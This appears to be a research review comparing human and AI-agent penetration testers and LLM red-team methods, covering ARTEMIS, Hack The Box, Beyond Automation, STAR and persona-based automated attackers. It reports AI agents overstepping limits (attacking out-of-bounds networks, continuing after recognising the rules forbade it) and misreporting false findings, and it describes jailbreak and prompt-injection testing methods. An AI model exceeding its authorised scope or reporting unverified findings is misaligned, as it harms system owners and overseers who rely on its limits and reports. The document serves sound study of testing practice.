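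Testers don't always grade the severity of their own findings reliably. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) lists the grade each tester proposed next to the final one. One professional rated a directory that exposed 27,000 users Informational, but its final grade was Critical. Another rated an exposed database program Critical, and its final grade was Low.

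### Ten professionals and ARTEMIS on a university network

Lin and colleagues tested people and agents on a large research university's live computer science network of about 8,000 machines. Ten professionals each received $2,000 and had up to ten hours of active testing, spread over four days. The researchers' agent, ARTEMIS, has a supervising model that directs other models to investigate targets in parallel. Another part tries to reproduce each finding before ARTEMIS submits it. ARTEMIS ran for 16 hours, but only the first ten hours counted.

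Each finding earned its severity points plus points for technical difficulty:

score = severity + difficulty of detection + difficulty of exploitation.

If the tester confirmed a flaw but didn't exploit it, the last term became a penalty of 0.2 times the difficulty of exploitation. For example, ARTEMIS found a Critical flaw in the servers that translate web names into addresses. The flaw had a difficulty of 2 for detection and 8 for exploitation, and would have earned 18 points if exploited and 8.4 if only confirmed.

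| Tester | Findings submitted | Valid | Severity | Difficulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Professional 1 | 13 | 100% | 44 | 67.4 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 82% | 54 | 41.2 | 95.2 |
| Professional 2 | 8 | 100% | 45 | 45.0 | 90.0 |
| Professional 4 | 13 | 100% | 64 | 21.8 | 85.8 |
| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
| Codex, GPT-5 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |

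The better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. It would also have come second if only severity had counted, but Professional 1 would have dropped from first to fourth. The scoring was designed to reward technical skill over easy finds, and Professional 1 won with only one Critical finding. A university deciding what to repair first would probably have preferred Professional 4's report.

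Many of the severe flaws found were never exploited. The published scores add up only if Professional 4 confirmed four of six Critical flaws without exploiting them, all in outdated software with known weaknesses. By the same arithmetic, ARTEMIS left two of its five Critical flaws unexploited.

False alarms were the agents' clearest weakness. The researchers rejected two of the ten professionals' 71 findings, two of 11 from the better version of ARTEMIS (it had labelled one Critical and the other High), and five of 11 from the GPT-5 version. In one case, ARTEMIS took the server's "200 OK" response to mean that it had logged in with a default password, and reported this as a finding. The server had sent it back to the login page, which anyone looking at a screen would have noticed.

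Lin and colleagues compare $18 an hour for ARTEMIS with $60 for a professional, but the $18 version came seventh. The version that came second cost $59 an hour, which is about a professional's usual pay but well below what these participants received. Neither ARTEMIS figure includes the cost of the researcher who watched each agent throughout and could stop it.

The ranking also compares ARTEMIS with individual professionals. As a group, the professionals found 49 different flaws, while the better version of ARTEMIS found nine. Most of the professionals found the same two flaws, but most of the other flaws were found by only one or two people, so a second professional would usually have added a good deal. Such tests normally last one or two weeks. The university's staff also knew about this test and allowed actions they would otherwise have blocked. The order might have been different in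 a longer test or one with active defenders.

### Severe flaws that only one side found

Eight of the ten professionals found a Critical flaw that let anyone control certain Windows computers through a web page. ARTEMIS examined the same device but missed the flaw. It works through typed commands and struggles with graphical screens, so it looked up the device's known weaknesses, reported some minor faults and moved on. Professional 2 also found a Critical flaw that exposed login details from a university database. Neither version of ARTEMIS reported that flaw.

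Relying on typed commands helped ARTEMIS elsewhere. Modern browsers would not load the page of an old server-management system, so the professionals gave up and none of them got in, but both versions of ARTEMIS took control of it. ARTEMIS was also better at following up leads. Professional 2 made a note to look at a directory server later but never went back, whereas ARTEMIS could send another model to investigate a lead while it continued its main search.

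Lin and colleagues then ran what was in effect a small test of human-first handoffs. They gave the GPT-5 version of ARTEMIS hints about four flaws that people had found and ARTEMIS had missed. The hints came at five levels of detail, and each attempt could last up to two hours. It found every flaw at least once, but succeeded in only eight of the 20 attempts. With the most detailed hints, it found three of the four flaws. When told only which machine to examine, it found one, and it often reported something less serious and moved on. The researchers conclude that ARTEMIS had more trouble recognizing where a flaw might be than exploiting it. The evidence is slight, with only one attempt per flaw at each level, but it suggests that people should pass on what flaw they suspect as well as its location.

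The researchers designed the second version of ARTEMIS after comparing the agent's behaviour with Professional 2's, so some of its later method came from a human competitor.

### Newer models

ARTEMIS used models from 2025, and no rerun with current models appears to have been published. The closest update comes from UK AISI, which tests models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average. An early version of Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 and finished the whole attack in three of ten attempts. AISI reported that a later version finished it in six of ten and also completed a second simulation that no model had solved before.

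A current model in ARTEMIS would therefore probably find and exploit more than the 2025 models did. But the simulation has a fixed goal, so it doesn't measure how many false findings an agent would report on a real network. Models still report false findings. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that Mythos found one low-severity bug in curl, along with several false positives and an issue that the project considered insignificant. Researchers at Cisco got better results when they told models to make each claim checkable and then check it, which is similar to ARTEMIS's reproduction step.

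### The Hack The Box contest

In a much larger comparison, AI did better on average, but people did better at the very top. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report*, published in March 2026, covers NeuroGrid, a 72-hour contest held in November 2025. Of the teams that attempted at least one of its 36 puzzles, 120 used AI agents and 958 didn't. The puzzles had built-in solutions, like those on Crucible, and nobody graded severity.

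| | AI teams | Human teams |
|---|---|---|
| Solved at least one puzzle | 87 of 120 | 441 of 958 |
| Puzzles solved, among teams that solved any | 27% | 16% |
| Best team | 32 of 36 | 36 of 36 |

Hack The Box's headline figure is that AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times the human rate. This figure is the average of the AI-to-human ratios for each puzzle, so a puzzle that very few people solved could raise it sharply. Among the top 5% of teams, the ratio fell to 1.69.

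The sources disagree about speed. According to the report, the top 5% of AI teams were about four times as fast as the top human teams, and AI teams as a whole were 1.4 times as fast. But Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported that AI teams were slightly slower on average among all teams that solved anything. According to IT Brief, weaker AI teams were 12.5% slower than comparable human teams because they got stuck in unproductive loops. The top 5% is also only six of the 120 AI teams, so the fourfold figure rests on a very small sample.

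Teams classified themselves by choosing between an AI contest and a human-only contest, which were separate events with the same puzzles. Entrants to the AI contest needed an agent that could connect to the site, and the top three teams would share $50,000 in AI credits. These entrants were probably more skilled and committed than the average entrant to the human contest, where more than half of the active teams solved nothing. A team could be one person. In *Neurogrid CTF*, diemoeve describes entering the human contest alone and finishing in the top four.

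The human teams may also have used AI. Contest organizers can switch off the official connection for agents, but players could still consult a chatbot in another window, and Hack The Box's *MCP Server options for admins* acknowledges that some players already use AI.

Among the top teams, selection instead favored humans. There were eight times as many human teams, so an exceptional one was more likely to be human, just as a large crowd helped people in *The Attacker Moves Second*. But the number of teams doesn't explain everything. All 120 AI teams combined solved 33 puzzles, only one more than the best AI team, and the winning human team solved the three that no agent could. Adding more agents seems to have brought much less variety than adding people would have.

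Hack The Box's later *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team* adds little evidence on whether AI agents make teams perform better. In the company's 2026 contest for businesses, 17 of the top 25 teams had an account for an AI agent, but the company accepts that strong teams may simply adopt new tools sooner. Agents submitted only 4.2% of the solutions. The rules allowed AI as a co-pilot and excluded puzzles solved autonomously, so the contest couldn't show what agents would have done by themselves.

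### Agents first, then a person

*Neurogrid CTF* (0ca, 2025) describes a NeuroGrid entry that began with automation. 0ca first ran an agent with a free model on all 36 puzzles, and it solved eight. Stronger models solved ten more. 0ca then worked interactively with a model on some of the remaining puzzles and solved another five, but found this expensive and handed the rest to two other coding agents, which solved seven between them. 0ca's agents finished fifth, with 38 of 45 flags.

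The order saved human time because nobody had to look at the puzzles a free model could solve. The five may not have needed human help, since a different agent solved even more without close human guidance. But 0ca kept one job throughout, noticing when an agent gave up and encouraging it to try something else. *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions* (2026) similarly recommends that a person help the agent plan, recognize conclusive evidence and get out of dead ends.

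With earlier tools, the model planned and a person carried out the commands. PentestGPT came 24th of 248 teams in one contest this way, but *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (2026) identifies the person's typing as the bottleneck. *Big Enough to Break Out* (2026) tested an old and a new version of PentestGPT. When a step needed a graphical interface, the person working with the old version described what was on the screen. Such descriptions would have helped ARTEMIS with the Windows computers.

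### People steering an agent

*Beyond Automation* is the best test of whether a person and an agent do better together. It paired 40 testers by experience and gave one randomly chosen member of each pair an AI agent, Claude Code running a DeepSeek model. This random assignment avoids the selection problem in the Hack The Box data. Each tester had eight hours on an identical copy of a network and knew only its entry address and which parts they were allowed to attack. The study also ran the agent once with no human help.

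| | People alone | People with the agent | Agent alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean severity score | 26.75 | 65.95 | 76 |
| Mean number of findings | 5.6 | 15.3 | 22 |
| Reached the internal network | 3 of 20 | 13 of 20 | No |
| Attacked something out of bounds | 2 of 20 | 15 of 20 | Yes |
| Total out-of-bounds actions | 8 | 505 | 73 |

The agent made people much more productive, including at finding serious flaws. They averaged 9.4 High or Critical findings with it and 4.1 without. But the average person with an agent scored lower than the agent alone. People helped by getting deeper into the network. Thirteen of the 20 assisted testers reached its internal systems, while the agent alone kept working on one website in the outer part, where it found many flaws. A severity score that adds up separate findings barely reflects this difference, although a network's owner would worry far more about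 an intruder inside it than one stuck outside.

A single run is weak evidence about the agent, since an agent that gets inside half the time would fail half of such tests, but the records do show how people helped. All 20 assisted testers began by giving the agent the whole task, with a goal and a list of permitted targets. They then sent 1,131 messages in total to intervene, with each tester sending one about every eight and a half minutes. In nearly half of the messages they told the agent what to do next, and in about a fifth they restricted or stopped it. The agent stayed on its existing path after 65% of the messages, so most were adjustments rather than changes of plan.

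Some changes of plan got testers into the internal network. One tester moved the agent from the website that the unaided agent had spent its effort on to a finance application, which led inside. Another got in after the agent reported that it had exhausted every route and the tester asked it to explore more widely. A third accepted a similar report and stopped. Agents also helped testers. For example, one corrected a tester's misreading of how the network was connected.

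Working with the same agent made people's attacks more alike. Of the 13 assisted testers who reached the internal network, 12 got in through the finance application. Two people working without AI got in through the network's gateway, which no assisted tester managed to do. The highest individual score, 158, went to someone working without AI.

The groups therefore complemented each other. The assisted testers found 58 flaws that the others missed, while people working without AI found 16 that the assisted testers missed, including ten rated High and one rated Critical. The totals imply that the unaided agent found another eight that none of the 40 people reported. An organization that could afford it would get the widest coverage from an unaided agent, assisted testers and a few people who work without AI at least until they have formed their own ideas. The study didn't test that or any other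 sequence.

The extra findings also made more work for reviewers, who rejected about 105 of the assisted group's 411 candidate findings (26%) and roughly 27 of the 139 from people working alone (19%). These rates are fairly close, so most of the extra checking came from the larger number of findings. One assisted report described an account takeover that nobody had demonstrated, and another attributed a real leak to the wrong machine.

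Out-of-bounds actions were a more serious problem. Four testers accounted for 87% of those in the assisted group, but most of the group had at least one. In one case, the agent suggested attacking a forbidden network and the tester chose that option from its list. The agent later recognized that the original rules excluded the network, but continued because the tester had approved it. Human oversight evidently isn't enough when one instruction can set off dozens of actions, so *Beyond Automation* recommends blocking forbidden targets in the network itself. Newer models still need such limits. UK AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of 122 test runs in July 2026, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Lin and colleagues saw no out-of-bounds actions by ARTEMIS, but someone was watching it throughout.

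### Applying this to AI models

Penetration testers can usually settle whether a flaw is real by exploiting it. A tester who claims to control a server can create a file on it, and others can check that the file exists. The hijacking of an AI agent can often be verified in the same way. The grades in the table above also apply to hijacked agents with little change, because they depend on how much access the attacker gained.

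The grades are harder to apply to harmful answers, because "complete control" has no obvious equivalent. An expert has to judge whether a weapon recipe would work, whether it tells the user anything new and how much skill the user would still need. This difficulty affects automated attackers more than people. Feffer and colleagues found that instructions for human red teamers usually treat evaluation as a separate step after the attack, while instructions for automated ones build it into the attack loop. An automated attacker with a faulty judge therefore keeps steering towards answers that aren't dangerous, whereas a person who misjudges an answer makes only one mistake.

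Repeating an attack also matters more with language models than in penetration tests. A default password works every time, whereas a jailbreak might work once in a hundred tries, so a report on a model needs a success rate as well as a severity grade. A developer who combines them into one number could rank a reliable way of making a chatbot swear above an unreliable way of getting it to help with a weapon.

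## How the choice of human testers changes what is found

The people in studies that compare human testers with automation range from crowdworkers paid by the task to professional penetration testers, and even within one group a few people do most of the work. Researchers usually treat them all as one category, but a developer who wants people to test first has to decide which people to use. Testers can differ in expertise, background and time already spent on the same target, and the quality of the evidence that each difference matters varies widely.

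### A few testers do most of the work

About 50 of the 324 crowdworkers who attacked Anthropic's models for Ganguli and colleagues produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Some workers were much better than others at drawing harmful replies. The most prolific weren't necessarily the most useful, because Anthropic paid for each set of five conversations, so quick workers earned more, and some of them reused a single template with a word or two changed.

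The researchers found that these differences had not distorted their main result, which was how hard each type of model was to attack. Differences between testers may matter less for ranking models than for listing flaws, where one unusual person can find a flaw that nobody else would.

The prompt-injection arena of late 2025 was at least as unequal. The 50 most active of its 464 participants accounted for about 88% of activity, whether measured by attempts, submissions or successes. Dziemian and colleagues looked for groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios, and found five. The four groups that worked in the most scenarios were each written entirely by one person, a different person for each group, and nine people contributed to the fifth. The most widely effective template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

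The method partly explains this pattern, because grouping attacks by similar wording tends to collect one person's rewrites of their own template. Other participants may have had the same idea and worded it differently. But if nobody else would have come up with these four templates, a small team could have worked just as hard and missed them all. A random 50 of the 464 participants would have had an 11% chance of including the person who wrote the most effective template, and a 37% chance of including at least one of the four people who wrote them.

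The image-generator contest that supplied the seeds for *From Seed to Harvest* depended even more on one person. *Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) reports that 214 people tried at least one prompt in the contest's first round and 88 submitted something. One participant tried 7,161 prompts, more than half of the total, and made about 37% of the submissions. The organizers included only a sample of that person's entries in their analysis. When Quaye and colleagues later picked 1,000 seeds for language models to expand, they drew them from as many contestants as possible. Otherwise, many of the generated prompts might have reflected one person's habits.

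### Expertise

AI developers choose experts to suit the risk, but there is little direct evidence of how much this choice changes what testers find. The clearest sign in the data from Ganguli and colleagues is that none of the crowd's attacks asked for a malicious program, even though the models had learned from some Python code. The researchers suggest that recruiting more domain experts might have led to such attacks, or that the instructions could have mentioned them.

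Expertise also matters for judging the replies. *STAR*, a 2024 project led by Google DeepMind, had medical professionals rate conversations about medicine and fact-checkers rate those about public affairs. It reports no comparison with lay raters on the same conversations, so it doesn't show how much expertise changed the ratings.

Quaye and colleagues cite earlier work in which experts, both practitioners and academics, found a narrower range of failures than a crowd did, sometimes because the experts lacked the cultural background to recognize a problem. People in the same profession also find different problems from one another, as the ten penetration testers on the university network did.

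None of these studies gave experts and lay testers the same model, brief and amount of time. The case for experts rests mainly on the sensible assumption that someone who doesn't know chemistry can't tell whether a dangerous recipe would work.

### Background

*STAR* tested whether a person's background affects their attacks and judgements. Its testers held 8,360 conversations with a Google model. In some, testers were told to make the model produce hate speech or stereotypes about a particular race, gender or combination of the two. *STAR* assigned half of these attacks to members of the targeted group and half to non-members. It then compared the judgements of raters from inside and outside the group.

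| | Members of the group | Others | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that broke the assigned rule | 26% | 29% | 0.30 |
| Attacks that broke any rule | 41% | 35% | 0.10 |
| Conversations rated as hate speech | 50% | 41% | below 0.01 |
| Conversations rated as stereotyping | 44% | 41% | 0.37 |

Background made a clear difference only to judgements of hate speech. Across both kinds of harm, members of the group flagged 45% of conversations. The figure for other raters is 30% in the paper's text but 38% or 39% in its tables. The table figures fit the separate rates for each harm much better, so the real gap is probably about seven percentage points. Members weren't significantly better attackers, although a modest advantage could have gone undetected.

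Raters who belonged to the group also objected more often to indirect references and supposedly positive stereotypes. Other raters objected more often when the model did not challenge a user's offensive remark, and they were more willing to accept a disclaimer as an excuse. If two raters disagreed by at least two steps on a four-point scale, a third read the conversation and both explanations before giving a verdict. The project kept all three opinions so that a developer could see why raters disagreed about a finding.

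In the image contest, contestants and professional raters disagreed far more. Five of 14 trained raters checked each of about 1,500 submissions.

| Type of harm | Images contestants reported | Images at least one rater put in this category | Images at least three raters put in this category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 821 | 828 | 769 |
| Violent | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |
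| Hate symbols or harassment | 36 | 119 | 4 |

If the organizers had kept only the harms that a majority of raters confirmed, they would have kept most of the sexual images and at most three of the 407 images reported for stereotypes. Triage by a panel like this could remove almost all of a category of harm before anyone passed it to automation. The organizers think people's backgrounds explain the disagreement, and acknowledge that their raters were probably much less diverse than the contestants. But the two groups may also have understood the questions differently. When asked which communities an image affected, at least three raters chose body type for 1,351 images, while contestants chose it for 86.

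Automated filters missed a different set of harms. The raters judged 731 prompts unsafe, and the text filters passed 504 of them (69%). Most of those (87%) produced pictures that the raters also judged unsafe. Filters that examined the pictures missed only about 14% of the ones that people considered unsafe.

These rates would be lower for ordinary use because the contest rewarded prompts that looked innocent. The raters also saw both the prompt and the picture, while the text filters had only the prompt. A prompt counted as unsafe unless at least three of the five raters called it safe, so doubtful cases made the filters look worse. Even so, a developer who relied on the text filters alone would have missed most of what the raters objected to.

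Asking people to test for prejudice against their own group can distress them. Participants in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026) said that a risk they had known only in the abstract became personal, and one described the psychological strain. *STAR* suggests that members of a group add more as raters than as attackers, but raters still have to read the results. A developer who wants their judgement should at least offer them breaks and let them opt out, as *STAR* did.

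### Fresh testers

The best evidence for bringing in new people comes from bug bounties, in which companies pay outsiders who report security flaws. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016) studied 35 public programmes on the website HackerOne in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*. They found that each researcher could expect to find only a limited number of flaws in any one programme, but that the total grew faster than the number of researchers.

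In their model, a researcher is certain to find a first flaw, and the probability of reaching each further one is a constant fraction β of the probability of reaching the one before. The expected total for one person is then

1 + β + β² + β³ + … = 1 / (1 − β).

If β were 0.8, for example, the average researcher would find five flaws, no matter how long the programme ran. A newcomer would start at the beginning of the series and might look in places nobody else had tried.

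Adding people has a very different effect from adding machines. In Böhme and Falk's fuzzing experiments, finding one more flaw in the same time could take twice as many machines. Those machines all ran the same fuzzer, whereas each new person brings different skills and habits. However, Maillart and colleagues observed existing programmes rather than assigning people to them at random. Programmes with more flaws or better rewards probably attracted more researchers, which would also make the total number of flaws found rise quickly with the number of people.

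The rate of discovery fell after a programme's launch, roughly in proportion to 1/*t*<sup>0.4</sup>, where *t* is the time since launch. At that rate, researchers would find about a quarter as many flaws in week 32 as in week one. Some of the decline came from researchers leaving for newer programmes, where easy finds were still available. Flaws found later earned higher rewards on average, perhaps because they were more severe or because companies had to pay more to keep people looking. Maillart and colleagues recommend moving researchers between programmes and regularly bringing in new ones.

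Attacks on AI models might not follow the same curve. In the arena, successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout. But participants could reuse a working template across scenarios, so this didn't necessarily mean they kept finding new techniques. A company that invites the same twenty testers to every release could see a steady success rate long after they had run out of new ideas.

### What the instructions tell people to look for

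Even a varied group will find little in an area that its instructions steer it away from. *STAR* told each tester which rule to get the model to break, how aggressive to be, what kind of user to imitate, and sometimes which demographic group to target. It also told them to settle on a topic before starting. The researchers then sorted these conversations into 20 themes, along with complaints from real users and samples from two more open-ended exercises, Anthropic's crowdworker project and a three-day public contest at the hacker conference DEF CON in 2023. These are some of the themes, with their share of each collection.

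| Theme | Anthropic's crowd | DEF CON | *STAR* | Users' complaints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias, especially about women | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Requests for help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | under 1% |
| Financial and other personal data | 3% | 13% | under 1% | 1% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | under 1% | 1% | 30% |
| Software and image analysis | under 1% | under 1% | 0% | 13% |

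*STAR*'s testers concentrated on bias because the organizers instructed them to. The paper argues that open-ended instructions don't give broader coverage than specific ones, but the data only partly support this. The three largest themes made up 56% of *STAR*'s conversations, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. Detailed instructions let the organizers choose where the testers concentrated, but didn't broaden their coverage.

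That control still produced a finding that an open brief might have missed. The model was more likely to produce hate or stereotypes about some combinations of race and gender, particularly some groups of non-white women, even though it showed no such difference between races or between genders. The project could detect this only because it had assigned testers to specific combinations and collected enough attacks on each.

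The last two rows of the table show that testers in all three exercises hardly touched advice and recommendations, the subject of almost a third of users' complaints. Many of these complaints may have been about poor answers rather than harmful ones, and *STAR*'s testers couldn't upload documents as ordinary users might. Still, people who are told to attack a chatbot evidently spend little time using it in the ways that lead ordinary users to complain. Real complaints could therefore be a useful addition to the seeds testers write.

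Feffer and colleagues varied the instructions more systematically, but in simulated attacks by language models. They took five sets of instructions written for people and rewrote each to name one of three kinds of harm at three levels of detail. Overall, 18.3% of attacks succeeded when the instructions named only a broad harm, 16.1% when they named a narrower type, and 17.3% when they added a specific example.

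These averages combine opposite trends. As the instructions became more specific, the success rate fell from 14.6% to 12.5% for physical harm, but for psychological harm it dipped from 20.7% to 16.0% and then rose to 22.7%. On the largest open model tested, naming a severe physical harm cut the success rate from about 14% to 5%, apparently because the request triggered a refusal. A team that judged its instructions by success rate would then favour the vaguer ones, even though a success with the specific ones could reveal a more severe flaw.

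Short and long instructions did better (18.0% and 19.2%) than medium ones (14.9%). Instructions that defined the harm did worse (15.1%) than those that didn't (18.7%), though other features of the templates may explain that gap, as with the worked examples. The instruction properties in the main statistical model explained only about 6% of the variation in results.

Feffer and colleagues conclude that the range of risks an exercise covers is "a design decision rather than a discovery". For human testers, *STAR* is better evidence of this than simulations are, because a language model may refuse when given a definition of harm, while a person might find the definition a helpful guide to what counts. The researchers accept that simulations can't replace a study of human testers.

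### Simulated people

If background matters and recruiting is expensive, a developer might ask a language model to imitate different kinds of people. Deng, Yan and colleagues (2026), at Apple and Carnegie Mellon University, tried this in *PersonaTeaming*. They started with RainbowPlus, an existing automated attacker that rewrites seed prompts to fit different categories of risk and styles of attack. They added a persona, a short description of an imaginary person, and had the attacker rewrite each prompt as that person might.

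The researchers wrote four personas, two of them expert attackers and two everyday users. In other runs, a language model invented a persona for each prompt and kept the new persona if it seemed to suit the prompt at least as well as the current one. Each run started from up to 150 seed prompts, and every rewritten prompt counted as an attempt. The results below are averages over six target models.

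| Persona | Attack success rate | Variety of wording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.3% | 0.592 |
| Political strategist (expert) | about 21% | 0.553 |
| Historical revisionist (expert) | 25.7% | 0.580 |
| Stay-at-home mother (user) | 14.3% | 0.565 |
| Yoga instructor (user) | 13.3% | 0.633 |
| Invented experts | 22.3% | 0.632 |
| Invented users | 16.0% | 0.670 |

Expert personas mainly raised the success rate, while invented users added the most variety. But the most successful persona's description included an attack idea, so its advantage may be weak evidence that imitating a person helps. The variety score measures how rarely prompts repeat each other's words, not whether they use different techniques. GPT-4o wrote the attacks, judged them and was one of the six targets.

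The study doesn't show whether personas can replace people, mainly because nobody compared them with the people they imitate. The researchers didn't ask real yoga instructors to attack the models, for example, so we don't know whether the simulated one resembled them. Deng and colleagues say that personas only approximate human perspectives and can be "fairly stereotypical". One participant in their user study said that most of the rewritten prompts sounded like outsiders describing a group. If that participant is right, simulated members of a group would probably miss the indirect insults that real members noticed in *STAR*.

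That user study involved 11 professional AI testers. Each spent about ten minutes rewriting prompts by hand and ten using RainbowPlus-style categories and attack styles, then thirty writing personas and editing the attacks the software produced from them. All 11 followed this order, so practice or fatigue could explain any change. The persona session was also three times as long as either of the others.

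Participants said the software's attacks surprised them, even when they had written the persona themselves. Several started from a suggestion and developed an idea that wasn't in it. One returned to a persona and added details about how they used ChatGPT. Participants who edited more of the software's attacks had more successes (a correlation of 0.79), while those who wrote more personas had fewer (−0.68). But more edits also meant more attempts, and with 11 people either correlation could easily be far from the true value.

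Ten of the 11 participants wrote at least one persona based on themselves. They were more reluctant to pursue harmful requests in the first person than through an invented character, and one recalled that writing "I" felt too close. Personas may therefore help people test ideas they would otherwise avoid, though the attacks may be less like what they would really say. Two participants saw the tool as a cheap substitute when no human testers are available, but the group broadly agreed that it shouldn't aim to replace people.

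### Blind spots and the order of testing

If people go first, automated testing may miss whatever they missed. The image contest and its automated expansion show how this could happen. An estimated 58% of the contestants were in North America, and almost none were in Africa or Oceania. The expansion named many more places, but a language model can change the name of a city and still miss an innocent-sounding phrase that is an insult there. Some contestants had used this kind of local knowledge.

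Automation filled one type of gap. Contestants had underused two of the seven attack strategies for hate and stereotypes, and the automated expansion applied every strategy to every seed. This combined ideas that people had supplied separately, but it doesn't show that automation could produce a new one.

The expansion also had gaps. The language models refused to write variants of some especially sensitive prompts, which helps explain why the final set was 350 short of the planned 28,000. A quarter of the seeds concerned bias, but one of the three image classifiers detected nudity, which doesn't show whether a picture is a stereotype. A problem found by human testers can therefore be included as a seed and still be missed when a program scores the results.

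*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) argues that collections of test prompts determine which harms become visible, and notes that most are in English. An automated attacker could plausibly inherit blind spots from the prompts it starts with, but none of these studies measured this directly. Researchers could test it by giving the same automated attacker equal numbers of seed prompts from a narrow group of testers and a varied one, then having a separate panel judge which harms each set missed.

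If automation goes first, its results could narrow what people try. Participants in Deng and colleagues' study instead said that the software's suggestions broke them out of repetitive patterns. But they had already worked by hand, so they had their own ideas before they saw the suggestions. The study also recorded what participants said about their thinking and didn't count the techniques they tried with and without suggestions.

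Researchers have measured narrowing in two similar situations. In *Beyond Automation*, nearly all the assisted testers who got inside used the same route, though they had worked alongside an agent throughout rather than after it. In AuditBench, AI agents that read an earlier tool's summaries asked far fewer questions. Neither result shows what happens when people read an automated report and then test by themselves.

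A developer could test, with little effort, whether seeing the automated report changes which techniques human testers try. It could give the report to half of its testers, withhold it from the other half for the first day, and then compare the techniques each half tried. It would have to assign testers at random and split the most prolific ones between the halves, since one exceptional person could otherwise skew the result.
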